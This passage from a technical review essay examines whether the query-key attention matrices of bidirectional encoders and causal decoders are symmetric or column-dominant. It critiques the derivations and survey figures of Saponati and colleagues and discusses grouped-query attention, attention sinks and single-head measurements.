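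The effect on similarity can be large. Suppose that all three tokens in the example attend equally to a, b and c, and that β is 1 for every pair of different tokens and 0 for a token paired with itself. The softmax then puts 1/9 in every off-diagonal cell and −2/9 in every diagonal cell, so the update shifts each token's attention from itself to the others, which are more useful. The update is still symmetric, but its weighted cosine falls from 0 to −1.

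Another simplification concerns the factors of M. Training changes W_q and W_k rather than M itself. Writing U for the sum of the terms βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼᵀ, a small gradient step with learning rate η changes their product by

ΔM = η(W_qW_qᵀU + UW_kW_kᵀ).

Saponati and colleagues give this formula and then treat the result as proportional to U. That would be correct if W_qW_qᵀ and W_kW_kᵀ were multiples of the identity, but they can't be, because a single head has low rank. Even if U is perfectly symmetric, multiplying it by different matrices on the left and right usually makes it asymmetric. With random initial weights and a U made of a few outer products, the first update has a symmetry score of only about 0.14.

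Repeated steps can restore the symmetry. If U = ggᵀ for a fixed vector g, each step adds a multiple of W_kᵀg to W_qᵀg, and the same multiple of W_qᵀg to W_kᵀg. The two vectors gradually align, and s approaches 1 as the part of M along ggᵀ outgrows the rest. A symmetric U therefore does make M more symmetric over time, provided that U keeps much the same direction during training. The shortcut is wrong mainly about how fast this happens. It also ignores AdamW's separate step sizes for each parameter, which make the update's direction differ from the gradient's.

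Saponati and colleagues also let xᵢ stand for the predicted token, which is a separate problem because neither kind of model can use that token's vector as input when predicting it. In a causal decoder, the prediction of "barked" in "the dog barked" comes from the position of "dog". The update therefore contains the outer products of "dog" with "the" and with itself, while "barked" affects only the β values. The causal update is still one-sided, because the query is never earlier than the key. The consequences are larger for masked-token training, because the first layer receives a placeholder at a hidden position.

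The derivation also traces the error at each position only through that position. This is exact in the last attention layer. In earlier layers, token j may gather information through attention that token i later uses, so the error at i also changes how j attends. Saponati and colleagues omit these indirect paths, so for a vision transformer trained to classify from its class token, their formula would update M only with that token as the query.

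### The conditions for symmetry

For two positions that both make predictions, a bidirectional step adds

βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼᵀ + βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢᵀ = (βᵢⱼ + βⱼᵢ)S + (βᵢⱼ − βⱼᵢ)A,

where S and A are the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of xᵢxⱼᵀ. If the two β values are equal, A drops out and the sum is symmetric. If they are opposite, S drops out and the sum is skew-symmetric. Saponati and colleagues assume the same sign and a similar size, on the grounds that predicting i from j is correlated with predicting j from i. The theorem is this assumption written in matrix form, so it is only as good as the reasons for expecting the two values to be close.

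A simplified model gives one such reason. Suppose each word has its own axis, a hidden position attends equally to all visible words, and the model starts by giving every word in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. After the first step on the value and output weights, the β for a hidden word v and a visible word u is proportional to

N(u, v) − N(u)/V.

Here N(u, v) counts how often u is visible when v is hidden, and N(u) is the sum of these counts over all v. With random hiding, N(u, v) and N(v, u) are equal on average. The two β values therefore differ only through the word frequencies divided by V, and this difference is small for words that often appear together.

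The approximation becomes worse as the model learns. In English, "Francisco" almost always comes after "San", but many other words can also follow "San". A model soon predicts "San" from "Francisco" with near certainty, so the error and the corresponding β approach zero. Predicting "Francisco" from "San" stays uncertain for longer and keeps producing updates. Near-equality is plausible early in training, but it does not follow from the objective.

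### Hidden tokens and visible tokens

A further difficulty, which Saponati and colleagues discuss in a remark, is that masked-token training links only some pairs of tokens in both directions. Only hidden tokens have a prediction error, so only they act as queries in the formula. If training hides a fraction p of N tokens, about (pN)² terms link two hidden tokens, and pN(N − pN) link a hidden query to a visible key. Only the terms between hidden tokens occur in both directions within one text. Their ratio to the other terms is p/(1 − p), or about 0.18 if p is 15% and 0.43 if p is 30%. They make up a fraction p of all terms. Saponati and colleagues put the amount of symmetric updates at about 25% on average.

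This count is too pessimistic in one respect, because over many texts, or many passes through the same text, random hiding makes each token in a pair sometimes the hidden one and sometimes the visible one. The chance that i is hidden while j is visible is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The one-way terms from different passes then add up to a symmetric total if the β values are close and each token has nearly the same vector whether it is hidden or visible.

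The second condition fails in the first layer. A hidden token usually enters the model as the mask embedding e, whatever word it replaces. Ignoring position, every term between two hidden tokens is therefore a multiple of eeᵀ, which is symmetric but carries no information about words. Terms between hidden and visible tokens have the form exⱼᵀ, with e always on the query side, and no later pass adds the reverse term xⱼeᵀ. The formula therefore predicts little symmetry between words in the first layer.

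Deeper in the network, the vector at a hidden position begins to represent the missing word, so swapping the roles of two words can produce roughly opposite pairs of terms. The indirect paths also let visible tokens contribute to learning as queries in every attention layer but the last. Both effects make symmetry more plausible beyond the first layer. This fits Saponati and colleagues' finding that late layers become more symmetric than early ones in their trained encoders.

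### The proof of column dominance

In causal training, the first token of a text is used only as context, and the last is used only as a query. Saponati and colleagues argue that most tokens are used as context more often than they are predicted, that context tokens enlarge the columns of the query-key matrix more than its rows, and that large columns must therefore outnumber large rows. The preprint's proof has a flaw at each stage.

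#### Row and column lengths

The squared lengths of the columns add up to the sum of all squared entries, and so do the squared lengths of the rows. An update therefore cannot enlarge columns more than rows on average. Columns can dominate only if their lengths are more uneven than those of the rows, with a few very long columns and many short ones.

The preprint uses the variances of the token entries to compare row and column lengths. Let aₖ be the variance of entry k among context tokens and bₖ its variance among predicted tokens, and let a and b be the sums of these variances over all entries. For independent tokens with uncorrelated entries and mean 0, the expected squared length of column k is proportional to aₖb, and that of row m is proportional to bₘa. If context and predicted tokens have the same variances, row k and column k have the same expected squared length.

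Saponati and colleagues derive a difference between rows and columns by assuming that a context token has equal variance in every entry while the predicted tokens have unequal variances. They show that each column is then longer, on average, than any row whose corresponding predicted-token entry has below-average variance. The other rows are longer than the columns. For example, if the context token's two entries have variances of 1 and 1 and the predicted tokens' entries have variances of 3 and 1, both columns have an expected squared length of 4, while the rows have 6 and 2. Because the longest row is longer than any column, the update leans towards row dominance under these assumptions.

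The assumption for a predicted token is the opposite, with equal variances for that token and unequal variances for its context. But every term βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼᵀ has both a context token and a predicted token, so it appears in both cases, with contradictory assumptions about the same two vectors.

#### How often each token serves as context

At position k of a text with N tokens, a token serves as context for N − k predictions, and k − 1 tokens serve as context for it. For a given word, the ratio of the two expected counts is

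Σₖ (N − k)Pr[tₖ = word] / Σₖ (k − 1)Pr[tₖ = word].

Saponati and colleagues take this ratio to be above 1 for most words because of statistical correlations in language. But both counts equal N(N − 1)/2 when summed over the whole vocabulary, because each pair of tokens has one context token and one predicted token. Most words can have a ratio above 1 only if a minority have ratios far enough below 1 to balance them. This would happen, for example, if every text ended with a full stop, because the full stop would then be the query in an unusually large number of pairs. That would tend to produce a large row.

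If a word is equally likely at every position, the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1, however strongly the word depends on its neighbours. Training on long windows cut from continuous text at arbitrary points nearly meets this condition. Even if "the" nearly always precedes its noun, over many such windows it appears about as often late as early. Saponati and colleagues acknowledge that causal and bidirectional training do not differ in this respect when words are independent and each has the same frequency at every position. Their calculation uses only the equal frequencies, so the result also holds without independence.

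#### From variances to large columns

The last stage of the argument starts from an inequality: row lengths vary more than column lengths at the end of training. It then uses a lemma that the distribution with the greater variance has more large values. Together, these imply that large rows are more common than large columns, but the stated conclusion is the opposite. Reversing the inequality would make this stage consistent, but the assumptions about the variances of context tokens support the inequality as printed.

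The lemma is also false. Let X be 2 or −2 with equal probability, and let Y be 10 or −10 with a probability of 1% each and 0 otherwise. Both have mean 0, and X has the larger variance (4 against 2), but only Y can exceed 5. The proof fails because its supposed lower bound on a probability grows with the threshold and eventually exceeds 1.

#### Effects of the softmax on rows and columns

The proof leaves out some ways in which the softmax treats rows and columns differently. Under a causal mask, early tokens compete with few others and take part in the attention of all later tokens. Suppose each position has its own axis, attention is still uniform, and the β values are independent with equal variance. In a long text, the longest columns then belong to the first two positions, and their expected squared length is about 1.8 times that of the longest row. The mask itself therefore gives columns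 a modest advantage.

A component that all tokens share has the opposite effect. Because the coefficients cᵢⱼ add up to 0 for each query, the shared component cancels on the key side but remains on the query side. If this component is concentrated in a few entries, the corresponding rows grow. Which effect is stronger depends on the token vectors and the course of training, so the gradient alone does not predict the sign of d.

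The only part of the causal argument that holds is that the reverse term is missing, so M lacks one source of symmetry. Column dominance may still be a real property of trained decoders, but it needs another explanation.

### What next-token training writes into M

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights of a causal language model early in training, keeping both the mask and the softmax. The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Each vocabulary word has its own axis, and training changes the query-key matrix directly instead of through two factors. For weights that start at or near 0, the paper gives the dominant term in each weight matrix after k gradient steps with learning rate η.

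The output weights grow first, roughly as kη, followed by the value weights as (kη)²/2 and then the query-key weights as (kη)⁴/8. The query-key weights grow last because a head can learn where to attend only after attending affects the prediction, and the values and outputs start close to 0.

These dominant terms combine three statistics of the training text:

- The bigram matrix B records which word directly follows which. Its entry for words u and v is P(u)P(v | u) − P(u)/V, the same form as the β values in the simplified encoder above.
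- The interchangeability matrix BᵀB gives high values to words that follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" might. It is symmetric.
- The context matrix Φ records how often one word occurs anywhere before another. It is directional, because "country" may precede "capital" more often than the reverse.

To obtain the query-key term, Im and colleagues multiply BᵀB by Φ, which scores how well each earlier word fits a possible next word, including through similar words. They remove the scores of future words and centre the rest, much as the softmax subtracts β̄ᵢ. They then assign each next word's score to the word before it, which acts as the query, and average over the text. The result measures how much a key helps predict the word after the query.

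If "France" often occurs before "Paris", and "Paris" often follows "is", the score of the query "is" for the key "France" tends to grow, although the two words have little in common. The reverse score depends instead on whether "is" helps to predict what follows "France", so there is no general reason for the matrix to be symmetric. The formula also does not imply that a few columns will be much larger than the rest. Similarity enters through BᵀB, but it is similarity between possible next words, not between the query and the key.

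The mathematical guarantee for this query-key term is weak. In the informal statement of the theorem, the allowed error is 13k⁵η⁵T for texts of length T, and the learning rate η is at least 1/T. The allowed error is therefore more than 100k times the coefficient of the dominant term, so the theorem constrains the query-key term little unless the matrix of text statistics is very large. The empirical support is stronger. Im and colleagues report that the learned weights of a model trained on natural language closely match their formulas, even beyond the early stage.

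Earlier theory relied on more artificial settings. According to Im and colleagues, Bietti and colleagues (2023) studied how transformers learn bigrams and pick up patterns within a text, but left out positional encodings and froze some of the weights or trained them separately. Nichani and colleagues (2024) also studied learning from patterns within a text, using structured artificial data and an architecture close to that of Im and colleagues.

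The sum of outer products in the gradient is a standard form of associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the raw score xᵢᵀMxⱼ equals the strength that training stored for the pair. An associative memory can store mutual links, one-way links, or links from a token to itself. Next-token training stores links that help predict the next token, whether or not the linked token resembles the query.

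### Word order as a source of direction

In the last row of the three-token table, causal training on a text and its reverse gives a perfectly symmetric total update. More generally, if every two words occur equally often in either order and are equally useful to each other, the direction that the mask creates in each text's update cancels out across texts. The part of M that deals with word identity therefore becomes directional only if the β values are unequal, or if there is both a mask and a preferred word order in the data.

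In a model with position vectors, the causal mask alone can make the positional part of M directional, even if the words are in random order. Deeper layers may acquire a similar bias without position vectors, because later tokens have attended to more text.

Conversely, data can make a query-key matrix directional without a causal mask. If the preceding word is more useful than the following one, a bidirectional encoder may learn a head that always attends one position back. With perpendicular position vectors pᵢ of length 1, the head's query-key matrix is the sum of the terms pᵢpᵢ₋₁ᵀ. Like the matrix of a single one-way link, it has a symmetry score of 0 and no dominant columns, since almost all its rows and columns have length 1.

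Natural language has a direction that affects how well models predict it. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (ICML 2024) compared models that predict the next token with models that predict the previous one. For large enough models, they found a small but very consistent difference in average log-perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. In theory there should be no difference, because the probability of a whole text is the same whether it is calculated from forward or backward predictions.

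Word order may still have a large influence on M even though this difference is small, because log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts, not which token of a pair acts as the query. Forward and backward models could predict equally well and still learn opposite links. If "the" precedes "dog" in the data, a forward model can use "dog" as a query and "the" as a key, while a backward model can do the reverse.

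*Reversal Invariance* (2025) makes the related claim that a causal mask assumes a reading order but does not by itself give the training objective a direction. It cites Saponati and colleagues in support, although they attribute direction to autoregressive training. The two positions are compatible if the mask ensures that one token of each pair is always the query and the order of the text determines which one.

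Training the same decoder on reversed text would help separate these causes. To the extent that word order determines the links, reversal exchanges queries and keys and roughly transposes M, which leaves s unchanged but turns column dominance into row dominance. The role counts of Saponati and colleagues also swap, so by their argument the rows should be large. If the columns were still large, the cause would more likely be something reversal does not affect, such as the special position of the first token under a causal mask.

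## Measurements of released models

The gradient argument gives a plausible reason for bidirectional encoders to have more symmetric query-key matrices, but no sound reason for causal decoders to have a few large columns. Saponati and colleagues looked for both patterns in many publicly available models. The difference in symmetry is clear among models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation, but much harder to interpret among newer ones. Causal decoders tend to have more directional matrices than encoders, with many exceptions.

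### Symmetry scores

Saponati and colleagues compute the symmetry score s and the directionality score d on layer-sum matrices, which has the drawbacks described earlier. For each model, they report the median across layers and the interquartile range (the middle half of the layers). Their symmetry table has 70 entries, 32 for encoders and 38 for decoders. Their directionality table omits two of the decoders, GPT-2 medium and Phi-2. The tables cover fewer than 70 distinct models because several appear twice, some under two names.

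The table gives a selection. The column on key heads matters later: in some models, several query heads share one set of key weights.

| Model | Attention | Key heads | Median s | Middle half of layers | Median d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.84 | −0.79 |
| ALBERT-base | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.58 | −0.08 |
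| RoBERTa-base | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.55 | −0.12 |
| BERT-large | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.44 | 0.41 to 0.52 | −0.03 |
| BEiT (images), seven entries | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.26 to 0.40 | varies | −0.15 to −0.10 |
| ModernBERT-base | Bidirectional | Separate | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | Causal | Separate | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 | −0.51 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Causal | Separate | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | −0.15 |
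| GPT-2 | Causal | Separate | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.18 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Causal | Separate | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.15 | −0.26 |
| GPT-1 | Causal | Separate | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | −0.18 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | Causal | Shared | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Causal | Shared | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | −0.24 |
| LLaMA3-8B, first entry | Causal | Shared | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.65 |
| LLaMA3-8B, second entry | Causal | Shared | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
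| Mistral-7B | Causal | Shared | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.58 |

Across the full tables, encoders have median symmetry scores from 0.18 to 0.77 and decoders from 0.00 to 0.19. ModernBERT is the only encoder in the decoders' range, and the next lowest encoder is a BEiT model at 0.26.

Size alone can't explain the gap, because encoders also score higher than decoders with the same dimensions. BERT-base and GPT-2 both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 entries per token, but BERT-base scores 0.51 and GPT-2 scores 0.15. GPT-1, which also has these dimensions, scores 0.07. BERT-large scores 0.44, while GPT-2 medium, with the same number of layers and heads and the same width, scores 0.17. The six-layer versions, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, score 0.43 and 0.19. Size may still explain part of the gap, since scores fall with size among the original BERT models, from 0.77 for BERT-tiny to 0.44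 for BERT-large, and most of the decoders are far larger than any of the encoders.

In these pairs, the symmetric part makes up about 76% of the matrix's squared norm in BERT-base and 58% in GPT-2. (If the scores contain the extra factor of 2 in the preprint's formula, the figures are 63% and 54%.) GPT-2 is a little more symmetric than an untrained model, whose two parts would be almost exactly equal. None of the 70 median symmetry scores is negative, so calling such matrices "directional" is misleading if it suggests that the skew-symmetric part is larger.

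Fine-tuning hardly changes the scores. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another has the same median as RoBERTa-large, 0.47, and the chat versions of LLaMA 2 have the same medians as the base versions. The language of the training text also seems to matter little for encoders. XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa trained on about a hundred languages, scores 0.51 in its base size and 0.49 in its large size, compared with 0.49 and 0.47 for the English RoBERTa models.

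The ALBERT scores have no spread because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so each of its medians is a single measurement. *Context Collapse* (2026) compares ALBERT with BERT to test whether this sharing enlarges the skew-symmetric part, as its theory of simplified transformers suggested it might, and finds no significant difference. In the survey, the skew-symmetric part makes up 14% of the squared norm in ALBERT-base and about 25% in BERT-base. The results differ on whether there is a gap between the models, but neither shows that sharing weights across layers makes an encoder noticeably more skew-symmetric. A significance test has little power here because each ALBERT model has only one distinct layer.

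### ModernBERT and position encoding

ModernBERT has bidirectional attention and was trained to predict masked tokens, so the theory predicts a high score for it. But its median score is 0.18, close to those of the causal models DistilGPT2 and LLaMA2-13B. ModernBERT's scores vary widely across layers, with a quarter of its layers scoring 0.36 or more. In LLaMA2-13B, a quarter of the layers score above 0.19.

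Rotary position encoding is one likely reason for the low median. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 instead add position vectors to the tokens, so a head that matches nearby positions can raise s. ModernBERT can't produce symmetry in M this way. Unlike BERT, ModernBERT also uses a narrow attention window in two thirds of its layers, so its more symmetric layers could be the ones that attend to the whole text. Scores for each layer would show whether they are.

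Among models with rotary encoding and separate key heads, the encoder ModernBERT is at 0.18, only 0.01 above the highest of the decoders. Those decoders, GPT-J, the Phi models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, range from 0.07 to 0.17. The survey's clear gap between encoders and decoders is therefore among models with other position schemes, and a single rotary encoder isn't enough to establish whether it persists in newer designs.

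Rotary encoding makes no obvious difference to s in decoders. GPT-Neo, which adds learned position vectors, has an s of 0.13 or 0.14 at all three sizes, and GPT-J, a rotary model from the same developers, has an s of 0.11. If position vectors raise s mainly through heads that match positions in both directions, they would raise it less in a causal decoder.

### Query heads that share their keys

LLaMA 3, Mistral and Mixtral have the lowest scores. Saponati and colleagues attribute these scores, like those of other decoders, to causal training, but the models' use of grouped-query attention fits the figures more closely. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, which saves memory during text generation because the model stores fewer keys. LLaMA3-8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads.

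Sorting the decoders by this one feature divides them without overlap:

| Key heads | Decoders in the survey | Median s |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each query head | GPT-1, the GPT-2 models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Phi, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Shared among query heads | LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA 3 and its later versions, Mistral, Mixtral and MobileLLM | 0.00 to 0.03 |

LLaMA 2 provides the best comparison. Meta trained the three surveyed sizes on the same data with the same position encoding, and only the 70-billion-parameter model shares keys. It scores 0.02, against 0.12 and 0.17 for the smaller two. Its size is probably not the reason, because MobileLLM-125M also shares keys and scores 0.03, while the similarly sized GPT-Neo125M has separate keys and scores 0.14.

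Shared keys could lower s in the models themselves. If a head's query and key weights both have full rank, M = W_qW_kᵀ is symmetric only when W_q = W_kB for some symmetric matrix B, so the query must use exactly the same directions of the token space as the key. In LLaMA3-8B, four query heads share a key head with 128 directions, so all four can be symmetric only if they use those same 128 directions. If the heads have to respond to different features of the query token, some of them must use other directions and become less symmetric.

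The low scores could also result from how they were calculated. In LLaMA3-8B, W_q has 4,096 columns and W_k has 1,024, so computing W_qW_kᵀ for the whole layer requires copying each key head four times, and the order of the copies affects the result. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) instead multiplies each query head's weights by those of its assigned key head, which gives the matrix that the head actually uses.

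In LLaMA3-8B, query heads 1 to 4 use key head 1, query heads 5 to 8 use key head 2, and so on. Repeating the whole key matrix four times end to end would instead pair query head 2 with key head 2 and query head 3 with key head 3. Only 4 of the 32 query heads would be paired with the correct key head. This mistake would lower s from 1 to about 0.13 in a layer of perfectly symmetric heads whose matrices are otherwise unrelated.

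Correct pairing, on the other hand, should often make the layer-sum matrix more symmetric. If four query heads share a component that matches tokens with similar ones, the four copies reinforce one another when added, while the heads' unrelated parts partly cancel. It would then be odd for nearly every model with shared keys to score as low as random weights.

Checking the code that Saponati and colleagues released would show which pairing produced the published figures, and calculating s for each query head with its own keys would show whether the heads themselves lack symmetry. Until these checks are done, the scores of 0.00 are poor evidence that causal training eliminates symmetry. The decoders with separate keys give a more reliable estimate of the effect of causal training, and their layers still tend slightly towards symmetry.

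### Directionality scores

Every encoder in the survey except the two smallest BERT models has a median d between −0.24 and −0.02. Most decoders have more negative medians, many of them between −0.5 and −0.8. Column dominance is therefore more common in causal models, but GPT-1, GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3.1-405B and MobileLLM-125M all have medians in the encoders' range.

GPT-1 is the most informative of these exceptions. It has the same causal mask, next-token objective, width and number of layers and heads as GPT-2, yet its d is −0.18 while GPT-2's is −0.58. Causal training is therefore not enough to produce strong column dominance, and another difference between the two models must contribute. They were trained on different text, and GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention while GPT-1 applies it after. Normalising before attention is not enough on its own either, because ModernBERT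 also does this and has a d of −0.04.

BERT-tiny is an exception in the other direction. This bidirectional encoder has the highest symmetry score in the survey and also the most negative directionality score, −0.79. It has only two layers, so the published median and quartiles nearly determine the two layers' values for each score. Assuming the usual quartile interpolation, the d values are about −1 and −0.57, and the s values are about 0.63 and 0.91. The layer with d near −1 must therefore have unusually long columns and no unusually long rows, although the symmetric part makes up more than 80% of its squared norm.

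That is possible because d counts only the rows and columns beyond a threshold. BERT-tiny's token vectors have 128 entries, so a random matrix of that size would have about three outlying columns at γ = 2, and one or two columns just over the threshold can determine the score. In the BERT family, the score weakens as the models get larger and this small-number problem shrinks: −0.33 for BERT-mini, about −0.22 for the next two sizes, −0.08 for BERT-base and −0.03 for BERT-large.

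Among the decoders, d also moves towards 0 as size increases. It is about −0.6, −0.37 and −0.17 for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3.1. Larger models may be less column-dominant, but the way the score is defined could also produce this trend. Suppose every model has a few very long columns. These raise the standard deviation of the column lengths so much that no ordinary column passes the threshold, while ordinary variation still puts some rows above the row threshold. At γ = 2, about 93 rows would pass in the 8-billion-parameter model and 373 in the largest, which is four times as wide. The total for the rows then grows and d moves towards 0, even if the very long columns stay the same.

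LLaMA3-8B appears twice with contradictory d scores, −0.65 and 0.01. Instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because it changes d by only 0.03 or 0.04 in LLaMA 2. The second entry looks more like a set of untrained weights. Its s is 0.00 in at least half of its layers, and the middle half of its d values lies within about 0.05 of the median. For random matrices of this size and γ = 2, half of the d values would fall within about 0.04 of 0. LLaMA3.2-1B shows the same discrepancy, with d of −0.59 in one entry and −0.02 in the other. The tables also list a "LLaMA3.2-8B", a size that Meta never released, with scores identical to those in the first entry for LLaMA3.2-1B. These errors don't affect the comparison of BERT with GPT-2, but they are a reason to recheck all the LLaMA 3 figures before using them.

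### Images, speech and models with two halves

Saponati and colleagues report that the difference between encoders and decoders holds for every type of input they examined, including images and audio. BEiT's results fit this claim for symmetry. BEiT learns by predicting hidden image patches, the visual counterpart of BERT's training, and its symmetry scores of 0.26 to 0.40 are lower than those of most text encoders but higher than those of all the decoders.

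These figures do not separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the input type, because all the decoders in the tables are language models. A causal image model such as ImageGPT, which generates pictures one pixel at a time with an architecture close to GPT-2's, would help, but the preprint does not cite it. The speech model Whisper, which the preprint does cite, has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text, so the two differ in input as well as mask.

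*Project Proposal*, a student project that lists Saponati and Sager among its contacts, says the original work covered vision models only briefly. It proposes comparing image transformers trained for different tasks, such as classifying pictures and dividing them into regions, and extending the analysis to diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Classifiers would be useful to include because they use bidirectional attention but aren't trained to predict patches from one another.

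T5 and related text models provide a better comparison because they pair a bidirectional encoder with a causal decoder, as the original transformer did, and the two halves share an optimiser and a training run. Saponati and colleagues find that the matrices are clearly more symmetric in the encoders than in the decoders, with no significant difference in directionality. Both halves are less directional than the decoder-only models.

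The symmetry in T5's encoder is surprising because the usual explanation, that tokens predict each other, does not directly apply. In T5's standard training, the encoder receives a text with some spans cut out, and the decoder writes the missing words. The encoder itself predicts no words, so its tokens never predict each other. The learning signal reaches them only through the decoder, by indirect paths that the theory of Saponati and colleagues leaves out. Bidirectional attention can apparently lead to symmetry without mutual prediction.

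T5 adds a learned number for each relative distance directly to the attention scores, rather than adding position vectors to the tokens. The symmetry of its encoder therefore can't come from heads that match position vectors in M, as some of BERT's might. The comparison between T5's encoder and decoder isn't perfectly controlled, however, because the decoder works on short spans and also receives information from the encoder.

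T5's encoder and decoder show no clear difference in column dominance. If the causal mask produced large columns, the decoder should have more of them than the encoder. This suggests that column dominance depends on something the decoder-only models share and T5 lacks.

### Attention sinks and outlier dimensions

Two features of trained transformers could produce large columns: outlier dimensions and attention sinks. Outlier dimensions are entries of the token vectors that are far larger than the others, often in the same few coordinates, either for every token or for particular tokens. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content. In causal decoders, the sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. In BERT, it is often a separator token. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing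 useful to add can put its weight on a sink.

If dimension k is an outlier, with entry k unusually large or small in all tokens, the model can compensate by rescaling row k and column k of M. Both then stand out, but d stays near 0. A long column without a matching row appears only if the model uses entry k differently in keys and queries.

In an attention sink, many different queries must give one token a high score, so the query side has to use whatever all the tokens have in common, which may be spread over hundreds of entries. The key side only has to distinguish the sink token from other tokens, and one entry is enough if an outlier dimension marks that token. The resulting singular mode is spread out on the query side and concentrated on the key side, which d measures as column dominance.

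Suppose a layer-sum matrix is the 768 × 768 identity, which favours similar tokens as purely as a matrix can. Twelve heads with 64 directions each could add up to it. Now add a sink mode of strength 10, with the query vector (1, 1, …, 1)/√768 and a key vector that has a 1 in entry k and zeros elsewhere. Column k becomes about 10.1 long and the other columns keep a length of 1. Row k is also slightly longer than the other rows, at 1.36. The scores change as follows:

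| Matrix | s | Weighted cosine | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity plus sink mode | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.76 |

The new d is about the same as the survey's most extreme values for any reasonable γ, but the matrix favours similar tokens almost as purely as before. If only the sink token has a sizeable entry k, the sink draws attention away from all the other tokens without changing their relative ranking. Strong column dominance is therefore compatible with the token-similarity reading for every token except the sink.

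This would explain why most causal decoders have negative scores, but the survey doesn't confirm it. Models can also create sinks through their query biases, which do not appear in M. LLaMA and Mistral have no query biases, so they must create sinks through M. GPT-2 has query biases and could use them instead. If it mostly did, its d should be near 0, but it is −0.58, much further from 0 than LLaMA2-7B's −0.26.

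A direct test would be to find the longest columns in each model and check whether the corresponding entries are outliers in the first token. Recalculating d without those columns would show how much of the score depends on sinks.

### Measurements of single heads

No independent group appears to have repeated the survey with the same two scores. Work from 2026 measures related properties of single heads, which avoids the problem of adding heads together.

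*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) measures the share of a head's squared norm that belongs to its symmetric part, which is (1 + s)/2. In every model it examines, at least 76% of the heads exceed the average share for random weights, and in one model 99% do. Some heads are almost entirely symmetric. However, the random average is only 1/2 + 1/(2N) for tokens with N entries, or 50.07% if N is 768, so a head with an s of just 0.01 exceeds it with a share of 50.5%. About half of untrained heads would also exceed it, so the result is good evidence that training makes heads more symmetric, but not that the effect is large.

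It fits the small positive scores of the decoders with separate keys. Adding up the heads can dilute the symmetry of a few, so GPT-2's 0.15 could come from many slightly symmetric heads or from a few strongly symmetric ones.

The same work also examines the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions along which it multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. When two tokens have components of the same sign along an eigenvector, a positive eigenvalue raises the score between them and a negative one lowers it. The paper's pairing score is 1 only if the nonzero eigenvalues form pairs of equal size and opposite sign. Each model's median pairing score is between 0.77 and 0.87, so the positive and negative eigenvalues come fairly close to balancing in the typical head.

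When sorted by size, the positive and negative eigenvalues are also roughly proportional to each other. Singular modes offer one possible explanation. For a mode of strength σ with cosine c between its query and key directions, the symmetric part has eigenvalues σ(1 + c)/2 and −σ(1 − c)/2. If all the modes of a head have the same cosine and act in separate planes, the ratio of these two eigenvalues is the same for every mode. Such a head would have the same preference in every mode, weak if c is near 0, rather than matching similar tokens in some modes and doing something else in others. Other arrangements could produce the same eigenvalues, so the cosines need to be measured directly.

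*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) also analyses the query-key matrices of single heads in released models. It ties their default eigenvalue pattern to the position scheme, whereas Saponati and colleagues point to the training objective. The position scheme explanation fits ModernBERT's low score, which is hard to explain by the objective alone. The paper also connects a measure of direction in each head's weights to the rotary frequencies the head uses and to what the head does.

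According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Jamil and Kapadia split the attention of 1,776 heads in five trained models into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. Every head had at least one eigenvalue with a positive real part, but a random matrix with the rank of a typical head would almost certainly have one too. In a more informative experiment, they truncated the two parts in all heads of GPT-2 Large at once and found that the model depends far more on the symmetric part. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reaches the same conclusion for the heads taken together.

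The two parts are similar in size in the surveyed GPT-2 models, where the symmetric part makes up 56% to 60% of the squared norm. Size is evidently a poor guide to importance, because the symmetric part, which treats query and key alike, is the more useful one in this causal decoder. Part of the reason may be that the skew-symmetric part gives every token a score of 0 with itself, so a model without its symmetric part cannot raise or lower a token's attention to itself through M.

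Masked diffusion language models would be a good test of the remaining explanations, but no one seems to have measured their query-key symmetry. These models generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds, so they combine bidirectional attention with masked-token training. LLaDA, one of the best known, has 8 billion parameters, rotary encoding and separate key heads. It could be compared with LLaMA2-7B, which is similar in size and has the same encoding and head structure, but a different mask and objective. LLaMA2-7B has a symmetry score of 0.12. A much higher score for LLaDA would show that the gap between BERT and GPT-2 extends to large modern models, while a similar score would suggest that the gap depends on the older position vectors.

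## Training runs that vary the objective or impose symmetry

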